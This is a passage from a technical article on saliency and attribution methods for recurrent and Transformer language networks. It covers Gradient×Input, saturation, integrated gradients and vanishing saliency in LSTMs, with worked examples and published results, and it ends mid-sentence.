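Readers usually want one score per word instead of 60 derivatives. Li and colleagues plotted every derivative in their sentiment heatmaps, but elsewhere they averaged the absolute values. Arras and colleagues summed the squares, which gives the squared length of the derivative vector. Denil and colleagues used Gradient×Input, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, and then took the absolute value of the sum.

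Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. "Hate" has the embedding (2, −1) and the derivatives (0.5, 0.5), and "movie" has the embedding (0.1, 0.1) and the derivatives (0.8, −0.2).

| Word score | "hate" | "movie" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| Largest absolute derivative | 0.5 | 0.8 | "movie" |
| Squared length | 0.5 | 0.68 | "movie" |
| Gradient×Input | 0.5 | 0.06 | "hate" |

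Every row uses the same network and derivatives, so the rows disagree only because each method combines the derivatives differently. The length of the derivative vector is the fastest rate at which the class score can rise as the embedding moves a fixed small distance in any direction. The sum of absolute derivatives, which ranks words in the same order as their mean, is the fastest possible rise if every number in the embedding can change by the same small amount. Both scores depend on the word's embedding only through the derivatives, so a word can score highly because of a direction in which its embedding has only a small component, as "movie" does here.

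Denil and colleagues derived Gradient×Input by going one step further back, to the word's place in the dictionary. A network can represent a word as a list with a 1 at the word's own position and a 0 everywhere else, and multiply this list by the table of all embeddings to get $e$. Raising the 1 to 1.01 makes the whole embedding one per cent longer without changing its direction. By the chain rule, the slope of the class score with respect to that 1 is

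$$\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_j}\,e_j$$

If the class score were linear, this sum would equal the change that occlusion measures. Gradient×Input is therefore an estimate of occlusion that takes little compute, and its sign shows whether the word counts for or against the class.

The drawback of Gradient×Input is that its scores depend on where zero lies. One could subtract (2, −1) from every embedding in the example and adjust the network's biases so that all its outputs stay the same. "Hate" would then have the embedding (0, 0) and a Gradient×Input score of 0, while "movie" would score −1.74. The derivatives wouldn't change. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the same effect on images of handwritten digits, using one network that received pixel values from 0 to 1 and an equivalent one that received values from −1 to 0. Their raw derivatives gave identical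 heatmaps, but Gradient×Input gave different ones. Zero often means black in images, but it has no assigned meaning in most embeddings.

Such disagreements also occur in practice. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence, processed by the Transformer BERT, in which "eastwood" had the highest score of all words by the length of the derivative vector and the lowest by Gradient×Input. A developer checking whether the network relied on actors' names could have drawn either conclusion.

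### "I hate the movie"

In Li and colleagues' heatmaps for "I hate the movie", each row is a word and each column is one of the 60 dimensions of its embedding. "Hate" had high saliency in all three networks, and the other words had much less. The contrast was clearer in the LSTM than in the simple recurrent network, and clearest in the bidirectional LSTM, where the other words' saliency was close to zero.

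Li and colleagues suggest that gates help LSTMs filter out less relevant information. This could explain why the simple network differs from the other two, but not why the LSTM differs from the bidirectional LSTM, since both have gates. If the plots show the derivative of the loss, the networks' confidence may also have contributed to the differences. A very confident network has small loss derivatives for every word, so on a shared colour scale its less salient words would be the first to become invisible. Dividing the saliency of "hate" by that of the other words would remove this effect, but Li and colleagues don't report these ratios.

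Li and colleagues' second example is "I hate the movie that I saw last night", which all three networks labelled correctly. "Hate" still stood out, although seven words follow it. The researchers took this as a sign that the derivatives, which tend to shrink with distance, had not vanished during backpropagation. The simple recurrent network also gave considerable saliency to words unrelated to sentiment, which the researchers describe as a failure to filter out irrelevant information.

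That may be right, but the heatmap alone can't confirm it. The network may be sensitive to "last" and "night", in which case the method has exposed a flaw in the network. Or small changes to these embeddings may affect the score while the words themselves make little difference to the decision. Removing "last night" and measuring the change in the score would help distinguish these possibilities.

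Both sentences are easy tests because "hate" is the only sentiment word in either. Any method that favours sentiment words would pass, including the variance measure, which does not depend on the network's decision. The heatmaps show that the derivatives can give sensible results, but not that they would reveal when a network had reached the right label for a strange reason. A sentence with a second clause, "though the plot is interesting", was much harder.

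### Saliency in a network that writes

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a sequence-to-sequence network, which produces a sentence instead of a label. One LSTM compresses the input into a vector. The network then generates the output one word at a time, based on that vector and the words already generated. Li and colleagues trained theirs as an autoencoder, which only has to reproduce its input, though such networks can also translate. They used 4 million English sentences averaging 22.5 words, and vectors of 1,000 numbers.

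A model that generates text chooses each word by classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a class, so the same derivatives can be computed at each step. Li and colleagues computed them for all the preceding words, in the input and in the output so far, and averaged their absolute values over the 1,000 numbers in each word's vector. Each square in their heatmap shows how sensitive the prediction of one output word is to one earlier word.

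When the network was about to output "hate", the region around "hate" in the input had more influence than the rest. The same was true of "movie", "plot" and "boring". This is a better test than the sentiment sentences because in a copying task we know that each output word should depend on its counterpart in the input. The match is also not trivial, since the entire input has to pass through a single vector. But Li and colleagues show only one sentence, and each output word matched a region of the input more than an exact word.

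Ding and colleagues tested the idea on real translation by comparing saliency with human judgements of which words correspond. They measured the alignment error rate, for which lower is better. For LSTMs translating from German to English, the error rate was 41.0 per cent with Li and colleagues' mean absolute derivative and 42.8 per cent with the network's attention weights, a built-in measure of which input words it draws on. Gradient×Input, which Ding and colleagues consider mathematically sounder, did worse than both, at 47.5 per cent.

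The order changed when Ding and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings many times and averages the derivatives. Gradient×Input improved to 31.4 per cent and the mean absolute derivative only to 39.4. The same reversal occurred in all six translation directions they tried. They attribute the weaker results of the mean absolute derivative to its lack of a sign, because a word that makes a translation less likely looks just as important as one that makes it more likely. In one example, the German word "nur" ("only") had high saliency for the English word "should", but its effect on "should" was strongly negative. The missing sign can't be the whole explanation, though, since the signed measure did worse without smoothing. A sign seems to help only if the derivatives are reliable enough for the sign to be right. Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment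 as a benchmark for saliency methods, because people often disagree about which words correspond.

Li and colleagues also found that as the output grew, the influence of the input faded and the words already written gained influence. When the network was about to write "boring", it was more sensitive to "plot" and "is", which it had just written, than to "boring" in the input. This is compatible with the match between input and output described above, because "boring" still stood out from the rest of the input.

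Li and colleagues interpret this as the network relying increasingly on learned patterns of which words usually follow each other. Distance from the prediction could produce the same pattern. "Plot" and "is" were only a step or two away, whereas the derivative for "boring" in the input passed back through every word generated so far, and derivatives often shrink over many steps.

Later evidence suggests that distance alone doesn't explain the shift, at least in other networks. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) studied Transformers that translate from English to French. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among all the preceding words so that their shares add up to a fixed total. Averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, the original sentence's share fell as the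 translation grew. A long recurrent path can't be the cause, because a Transformer can draw on the original sentence directly at every step. Voita and colleagues suggest instead that as the translation gets longer, there is less doubt about which source words to use next and more need to keep the sentence fluent.

Researchers have since used this balance to look for errors. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) studied 7-billion-parameter language models that were given five example translations before the text to translate. They tracked how information from each word mixes into the others, layer by layer, instead of using derivatives. In one faulty translation, the source text contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example, and the output was an exact copy of that example's translation.

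## Why a small slope can hide a large contribution

Li and colleagues tried the method on a third sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple recurrent network correctly labelled it very negative, but the heatmap was bright for the second clause and showed almost no saliency for "I hate the movie". Anyone who saw only the heatmap would conclude that the network had relied on "the plot is interesting" and would expect a positive label.

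They then ran "though the plot is interesting" through the same network on its own, and it confidently labelled the clause positive. Adding "I hate the movie" in front changes the label from positive to very negative. "I hate the movie" therefore contributes a great deal to the decision, yet its saliency was close to zero. So in this network, low saliency is not evidence of a low contribution.

The argument holds for the clause as a whole but doesn't show which of its words mattered. The network might give a negative label to almost anything followed by "though". Running "I love the movie though the plot is interesting" would have tested this, but Li and colleagues report no such control. A clause beginning with "though" is an odd input by itself, but this matters less than usual because they trained the network on fragments as well as full sentences.

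They first considered whether the derivatives for the early words had vanished on the way back through the sentence. They rejected this because the very negative label showed that the network had taken the first clause into account. But derivatives can vanish even when the network has used the clause, because it can store a word's effect in a state that hardly responds to further small changes in that word. They suggest instead that perhaps first derivatives only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not be enough for highly non-linear networks.

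If the heatmaps plot the derivative of the loss, "I hate the movie" may also look unimportant simply because it raised the scores of "very negative" and "negative" about equally.

The LSTMs gave different heatmaps for the same sentence, and these look more sensible. In the ordinary LSTM, the first clause was bright and the second much dimmer. In the bidirectional LSTM, both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" stood out. Li and colleagues take the first heatmap as a sign that the LSTM sharply reduced the influence of the second clause, and their introduction attributes the success of LSTMs to a sharper focus on key words. The failure in the simple network undermines this interpretation, because if a clause with almost no saliency can reverse the label there, a dim clause in an LSTM may matter just as much. Running the clauses separately through the LSTMs would have helped to check this,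 but Li and colleagues report that test only for the simple network.

### Saturation

Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a very small change in an input. Contribution is how much the output depends on an input's presence, compared with a stated alternative such as its removal. In a linear model, the slope is enough to work out the contribution. In a non-linear network it isn't, and three words are enough to show why. Take the network

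$$h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Each word is a single number, every weight is 1, and the output is the final state, $h_3$. Let the inputs be −2, 0 and 1, for a strongly negative word, a neutral word and a positive word. The states are then −0.964, −0.746 and 0.249, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_3} = 1-h_3^2 = 0.938$$
$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_2} = (1-h_3^2)(1-h_2^2) = 0.416$$
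$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = (1-h_3^2)(1-h_2^2)(1-h_1^2) = 0.029$$

The table compares these slopes with the effect of setting each input to zero.

| Word | Input | Slope | Size of change when set to zero | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0.029 | 0.513 | −0.059 |
| Second | 0 | 0.416 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.938 |

Removing the first word changes the output by 0.513, while removing the second changes nothing because its input is already zero. Yet the second word's slope is 14 times as large. The two slopes differ only by the factor $1-h_1^2$, which is 0.071. An input of −2 has saturated the first unit, pushing it close to its minimum of −1, where the tanh curve is almost flat. Moving the input from −2 to −2.1 hardly affects the unit, but moving it to 0 takes the unit back through the steep part of the curve, which the slope at −2 doesn't reflect.

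Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't fix this. The output is 0.249 and would be 0 if every input were 0, but the Gradient×Input scores add up to 0.88. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that gradients can mislead where the curve is locally flat.

Lowering the third input from 1 to 0.5 reproduces the whole pattern Li and colleagues found. The output becomes −0.241, so the "sentence" is negative. The third word alone gives a positive output, 0.462. But the slope is 0.942 for the third word and only 0.030 for the first.

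Saturation is a plausible cause in the real network too, because its units also use tanh. When a tanh unit is at 0.99, its slope is just 0.02. LSTMs and their gates can saturate in the same way. A word that pushes a gate to 0.99 has had almost its maximum effect on that gate, but the sigmoid's slope there is about 0.01, so very little of the derivative passes through.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports saturation in an LSTM that predicted the next word of a text. The researchers examined the score of the word after the first ten in each of 20 randomly chosen sections of the test data. They found the gradients difficult to interpret because they were so small compared with the scores.

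### Interaction

Slopes can also mislead when the effect of one word depends on another, as it does with "not". Suppose that a network computes

$$S = m \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and $m$ is −1 if the phrase contains "not" and 1 otherwise. For "not good", $m = -1$ and $s = 1$, so the score is −1. The slopes are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m} = s = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial s} = m = -1$$

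Both derivatives have size 1, so first-derivative saliency gives the two words the same score. Gradient×Input also gives each word the same score, −1. Neither method shows that "not" reversed "good" rather than the other way round, and nothing in the formula could, because $m$ and $s$ play identical roles in it. We call "not" the word that reverses because we know that $m$ is normally 1.

A more serious problem is that first derivatives can't distinguish this network from one that has no concept of negation. Consider a network that only adds:

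$$A = m - s + 1$$

For "not good", $A$ is also −1, and its slopes are also 1 and −1, so the two networks would produce identical heatmaps. If we replace "not good" with "bad", so that $m = 1$ and $s = -1$, the multiplying network still gives −1, but the adding network gives 3. The position of "not bad" in Li and colleagues' plots left open the same choice between negating and adding.

The second derivative across both inputs does separate the networks. It measures how quickly the slope for one word changes as the other word changes:

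$$\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial m\,\partial s} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial m\,\partial s} = 0$$

A nonzero second derivative with respect to two words means that they interact, but doesn't show which one reverses the other. There are also many more second derivatives to inspect. A ten-word sentence with 60 numbers per word has 600 first derivatives and 180,300 distinct second derivatives. Like first derivatives, second derivatives are local and almost zero in a saturated tanh unit.

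Interaction also means that a word's contribution has no definite size until we specify what the sentence is being compared with. In the three-word network, the third word raises the output by 0.762 when it is the only nonzero word, but by 0.881 when it follows the first word, so the words' separate effects don't add up to the output. Occlusion, which zeroes one word at a time, gives 0.881. The 0.762 figure is equally accurate, but it measures the third word's effect on its own.

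### Integrated gradients

In 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky criticised first-derivative saliency, which two of them had helped introduce to language research. They wrote that it relies on an "overly strong assumption that the decision score is a linear combination" of the inputs. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the assumption is needed only to treat the slope as a contribution, not to compute it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky removed words instead, while other researchers kept the derivatives but measured them at more than one point.

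Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. For a network with output $F$, the score of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real sentence. The method averages the slope along this line and multiplies it by the distance the input has moved. In practice, a program averages the slope at evenly spaced points.

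*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates saturation with the function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises steadily until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so plain saliency gives the input no importance, although setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. The slope is 1 for the first half of that interval and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

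Integrated gradients always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

For the three-word network with a baseline of zeros, the scores are −0.733, 0 and 0.981, which add up to 0.249. The first word, which had a very small score under plain saliency, now has a large negative score.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) handles saturation differently, with a method called DeepLIFT. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and passes these differences back through the network instead of slopes. The paper suggests that this could be especially useful for recurrent networks, because they often contain sigmoid and tanh units, but leaves open how to apply it to them. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for such differences, so two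 networks that give the same output for every input can receive different DeepLIFT scores. This can't happen with integrated gradients.

Completeness doesn't guarantee that each input gets the right share. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input. An older method from economics, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the effects, gives each input half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one method seems somewhat subjective.

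The choice of baseline matters at least as much. For "not good" in the multiplying network, a baseline of $m = 0$ and $s = 0$ gives each word −0.5. A baseline of $m = 1$ and $s = 0$, meaning no negation and a neutral word, gives −1 to "not" and 0 to "good". The second result fits better with the idea that "not" made the phrase negative, but to choose its baseline you have to know already that $m$ is normally 1. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the 60 numbers in a learned embedding.

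For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. They admit that this baseline isn't a valid input, and the points between it and the sentence generally don't correspond to real words either. The method therefore averages slopes over inputs that weren't in the training data.

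The integrated gradients paper also says that its method does not address interactions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) extends the method by applying it to its own scores, to measure how much one word affects another's importance. The paper compares two models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a Transformer, labelled the sentence positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and the pair "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network labelled it negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". These interaction scores come much closer to explaining how each model handled negation than a single score for "not" would.

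### Integrated gradients on LSTMs

Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on an LSTM translation system, using the sentence "good morning ladies and gentlemen". The German word "und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" mostly on "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 points along the line, compared with 20 to 300 for most networks, because the system was so non-linear. The example is reassuring, but an LSTM's scores can look plausible and still be wrong.

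To create cases where the right answer was known, Bastings and colleagues inserted marker words that determined the label into some of the training texts. They confirmed that a bidirectional LSTM had learned the rule, then measured how many of the highest-ranked words were markers. When one marker was enough to determine the label, integrated gradients of the class score found it almost every time. Rules that need two markers are harder and test interaction directly. In one of these rules, a marker counts only if another special word is present, and in the other, the label depends on the order of two markers. The table gives the share of markers found with three different baselines: zeros, the embedding for unknown words, and the embedding for the filler that makes texts equally long.

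| Texts and rule | Zeros | Unknown word | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, marker in context | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Film-review sentences, ordered pair | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Wikipedia comments, marker in context | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia comments, ordered pair | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the same four tests, using the length of the plain derivative vector identified only 0.50 to 0.56 of the markers, so averaging along a line clearly helped. But no baseline was best in all four tests, and a developer without the right answers could not have known which to choose. Averaging over 1,000 points instead of 100 made almost no difference. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be due to chance.

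Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tested the methods without planting any words. They masked the tenth of the words that a method ranked highest, retrained the network, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall faster than when they mask words at random. On their scale, 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that accuracy falls at once to the level it reaches when every word is masked. These are some of their results for bidirectional LSTMs with attention:

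| Data | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Full film reviews | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Artificial stories with questions (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| Medical records (diabetes) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |

Integrated gradients did best and plain gradients did worst on sentiment, the task where Li and colleagues' heatmap failed. The order was reversed on the other three tasks. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, and that integrated gradients, which take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, are rarely worth the extra computation.

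Two problems make the reversal less certain. The experiments used 50 points along the line, which may have been too few for some of these networks. Masking can also reveal the correct label. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, the retrained network can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. This makes a method look worse than it is, and it may affect signed scores more, because they pick out words that support the correct label. Even so, the gaps for the stories and medical records are large, and they count against the claim that integrated gradients are simply a better version of saliency.

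### A limit on any saliency map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Their result is about piecewise-linear functions, which consist of flat pieces joined together, like the output of a network built from ReLU units. On each piece, the function has the form $w \cdot x + b$. They considered two requirements for a saliency map, which gives one score to each input:

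- Under weak dependence, the map must be the same everywhere on a piece, and depend only on that piece's $w$ and $b$. This is a local requirement, and plain slopes meet it.
- Under completeness, it must be possible to work out the network's output from the map and the input. In a second version, it must be possible to work out the difference from a baseline's output, using the baseline and its map as well. Integrated gradients meet this version.

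No saliency map can meet both requirements in general. With $D$ inputs, each piece has $D$ slopes and one constant $b$, which makes $D+1$ numbers, but the map has room for only $D$. Two pieces with different parameters must therefore share a map, and the map can't reveal which of the two produced the output. (Strictly, this also requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, which the proof doesn't mention, since a contrived code could pack two numbers into one.)

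The theorem holds only "in general", so there are exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, the Gradient×Input scores add up exactly to the output, so slopes are enough. For methods that compare the input with a baseline, the conflict also disappears if the whole network is linear, or if the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece. The theorem doesn't strictly cover LSTMs or Li and colleagues' simple network, because tanh and sigmoid have no straight pieces.

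Srinivas and Fleuret propose scoring the network's biases as well as its inputs, including "implicit biases" for curved units. For a tanh unit, the implicit bias is the constant term of the tangent line at the unit's current input. In the three-word network, Gradient×Input overshot the output by 0.63, and the implicit biases account for exactly this excess: −0.342 at the first word, −0.299 at the second and 0.010 at the third. But these scores belong to units, not words. The second unit scores −0.299 although the second word is zero, because the first word's effect passes through that unit. Dividing the scores among the words would need a further rule.

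### What a slope measures correctly

Srinivas and Fleuret also give an example where integrated gradients are misleading. Their function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

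At (1.5, 1.5), increasing $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while the same increase in $x_2$ raises it by 0.1. Someone who wants to change the output with a small adjustment should choose $x_1$, and the slopes lead to the right choice at all three points. Integrated gradients would give $x_2$ the higher score at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but the scores reasonably describe how the output rose from 0 to 6, since $x_2$ had the larger effect for most of the way.

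Li and colleagues' heatmap can be defended on the same grounds. In the three-word network, adding 0.1 to the first input changes the output by 0.003, and adding 0.1 to the third changes it by 0.09. The slopes predict both changes well. Likewise, a tiny shift in the embedding of "interesting" may well have affected the output more than a tiny shift in "hate", as the heatmap indicates. This is useful for testing how well a network withstands small disturbances, and it requires only one backward pass and no baseline. But it doesn't show that the network made little use of "hate".

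However, people usually want to know the effect of removing a word or changing it substantially, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. According to them, a slope can approximate that effect if the network is roughly linear over the range of the change, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and a user may have no way of knowing whether it holds. Removal has its own problem, because a network may respond unpredictably to a blank it never saw in training. They therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on text with masked words, so that a missing word is a familiar input. For an ordinary network, a user can test whether the slope predicts the effect of a particular change by making the change and running the network again, but that already gives the answer the slope was supposed to estimate.

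## Why saliency fades for early words

Even in a three-word sentence, a saturated unit can make the gradient for a word small when the word contributed a lot. In longer sentences, an early word's derivative also shrinks during backpropagation, because most of the later updates reduce it. Saliency maps of recurrent networks therefore tend to be brightest near the end of the input, whether or not the network relied most on those words.

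### One Jacobian for each later word

A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output of a function with respect to every input. If the function is one update of the network, the Jacobian $J_k$ shows how a small change in the state after word $k-1$ alters the state after word $k$. For word $t$ in a sentence of $T$ words, the chain rule gives the simple recurrent network's derivative as

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_t} = v_c^\top\, J_T\, J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_t}, \qquad J_k = \mathrm{diag}(1-h_k^2)\,U$$

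Here diag turns a vector into a diagonal matrix with the vector's entries on the diagonal. The number of Jacobians in a word's product falls from $T-1$ for the first word to zero for the last.

An LSTM passes on two vectors, the cell state and the hidden state, so its Jacobian has four blocks:

$$J_k = \begin{pmatrix} F_k & P_k \\ D_k F_k & D_k P_k + Q_k \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the effects on the new cell state and the bottom row those on the new hidden state. The left column is for changes in the old cell state and the right column for changes in the old hidden state. Differentiating the LSTM equations gives

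$$F_k = \mathrm{diag}(f_k), \qquad D_k = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_k\odot(1-\tanh^2 c_k)\big)$$
$$P_k = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{k-1}\odot f_k\odot(1-f_k)\big)U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(g_k\odot i_k\odot(1-i_k)\big)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_k\odot(1-g_k^2)\big)U_g$$
$$Q_k = \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_k)\odot o_k\odot(1-o_k)\big)U_o$$

The old hidden state changes the cell state through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate, and $P_k$ covers all three effects. $Q_k$ covers the old hidden state's effect through the output gate. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) derive the same blocks in *h-detach* to study training.

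Multiplying these Jacobians adds up every route from the word to the final score. One route stays in the cell state until the last step:

$$v_c^\top\, D_T\, F_T\, F_{T-1}\cdots F_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial e_t}$$

On this direct route, each extra word adds only one more forget gate to the product. The table shows how much of the derivative remains if the gate has the same value at every step.

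| Forget gate | After 7 steps | After 20 steps | After 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% | 82% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about one millionth | practically nothing |

Each unit has its own forget gate, so a single unit with a gate near 1 can preserve a word's derivative while the others lose it. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) found that the forget gate was the main source of slowly fading patterns in the state of untrained LSTMs with random weights.

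The other routes leave the cell state and pass through the gates or the candidate, where their gradients are multiplied by recurrent weights. These gradients can grow, or shrink faster than the gradient along the direct route. Kanuparthi and colleagues show that with large weights they can outweigh the direct gradient, so the forget gates alone don't determine the full derivative.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) named the problem vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their derivation is simpler but exaggerates the fading. They follow only the hidden state and drop every term that contains recurrent weights, which leaves $D_k F_k$ at each step, whereas the direct route contains $D$ only once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell value close to zero, less than one millionth of the derivative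 remains after 20 steps under their formula, compared with 41 per cent along the direct route.

Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues make the opposite simplification in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020). Their Jacobian treats the old cell state as fixed, which removes the direct route. They trained 60 LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, and the longer a model's slowest-fading changes lasted, the better it tended to predict. That is plausible for a task that depends on earlier text, but the measured fading rates leave out the LSTM's main form of memory.

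The seven-step column helps explain why "hate" still stood out for Li and colleagues in "I hate the movie that I saw last night", where seven words follow it. With a forget gate of 0.9, "hate" would keep 48 per cent of its derivative on the direct route. It would still be brighter than "night" if the network was a little more than twice as sensitive to "hate" as to "night" before any fading. The test is even easier for the bidirectional LSTM, because the reverse pass reads "hate" second to last. The sentence is too short to show whether saliency vanishes over dozens of steps.

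### When a blank map is right

Fading is an accurate result if the network has really forgotten the word. Starting from an empty cell state and applying the LSTM's update repeatedly gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f_T\odot f_{T-1}\odot\cdots\odot f_{t+1}\big)\odot i_t\odot g_t$$

The content stored at word $t$ is multiplied by the same forget gates as the derivative on the direct route, so both shrink by the same factor. If those gates are 0.5 for 20 words, about one millionth of the content is left, and a saliency map that is blank at word $t$ is reasonably accurate. But if the word also changed later gates or candidates, its effect can outlast the content it stored.

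*Rethinking deep learning* (2025) gives a likely example of real forgetting. It used an LSTM to predict how much water is stored on land, which can depend on snow and groundwater from months before. Giving the network longer histories did not significantly improve its predictions. SHAP values, which estimate the effect of including each input, rose only slightly for the earlier months when the history reached 15 or 18 months. Both results suggest that the network made little use of the distant past.

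But a network can also remember a word perfectly while its derivative vanishes. Consider one unit with the update

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

If the first input is 1 and the next 20 are 0, the state settles at 0.96. If the first input is −1, it settles at −0.96, and if it is 0, the state stays at 0. The first input alone therefore determines the output, and would still do so after a thousand steps. But when the first input is 1, the derivative of the output with respect to it is only about $3\times10^{-16}$ after the 20 zeros. Once the state is near 0.96, each update multiplies any small disturbance by about 0.17, so changing the first input from 1 to 1.1 has almost no lasting effect.

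Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, analyse systems of this kind, which have two stable states. Such a system can store one bit (which of the two states it is in) for as long as it runs, even though its derivatives decay towards zero. They contrast this with a system with a single resting state, where the memory and the derivative fade together.

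The shrinking is useful because an update that removes small disturbances also protects the stored bit from noise. According to *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (2019), derivatives that shrink in this way are necessary for storing information reliably. A saliency map can therefore be blank for an early word whether the network has forgotten the word or stored it securely. Changing the word substantially and running the network again can distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues did roughly this when they tested the "though" clause on its own.

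### Boxes of signal in noise

Ismail and colleagues tested vanishing saliency on artificial data where they knew which inputs mattered. Each example was random noise, with 100 numbers at each of 100 time steps. They added 1 to every number inside a fixed box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box covered steps 0 to 30, 30 to 70 or 70 to 100, which gave three versions of the data. They trained a network on each version and measured how well its saliency map overlapped with the data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the overlap, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

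| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The early box is poor evidence for Ismail and colleagues' conclusion that an LSTM's saliency can't reliably detect important inputs at arbitrary times. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4 per cent, which is close to guessing with two classes, so it had not learned to use the box and its saliency map correctly didn't highlight it. The same objection applies to three other versions, in which the boxes moved between examples or came in groups of three, because accuracy was between 49 and 53 per cent. Only the middle box shows a real failure, because the LSTM was almost always correct and the rest of the input was noise.

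We can still learn something about training from the failure of saliency for early words, because training relies on the same product of Jacobians. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) explains that when this product vanishes, the weight updates contain no information about distant inputs. But LSTMs don't always have this problem. In most of Kanuparthi and colleagues' runs, an ordinary LSTM learned to reproduce symbols after a delay of 100 steps.

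The bidirectional LSTM's failure on the early box is odd, since its reverse pass should process that box last. Perhaps the readout used only the output at the final time step, where the reverse pass has processed just one step of input.

The overlap measure has problems of its own. For input values $x_i$ with saliency $R_i$, it is

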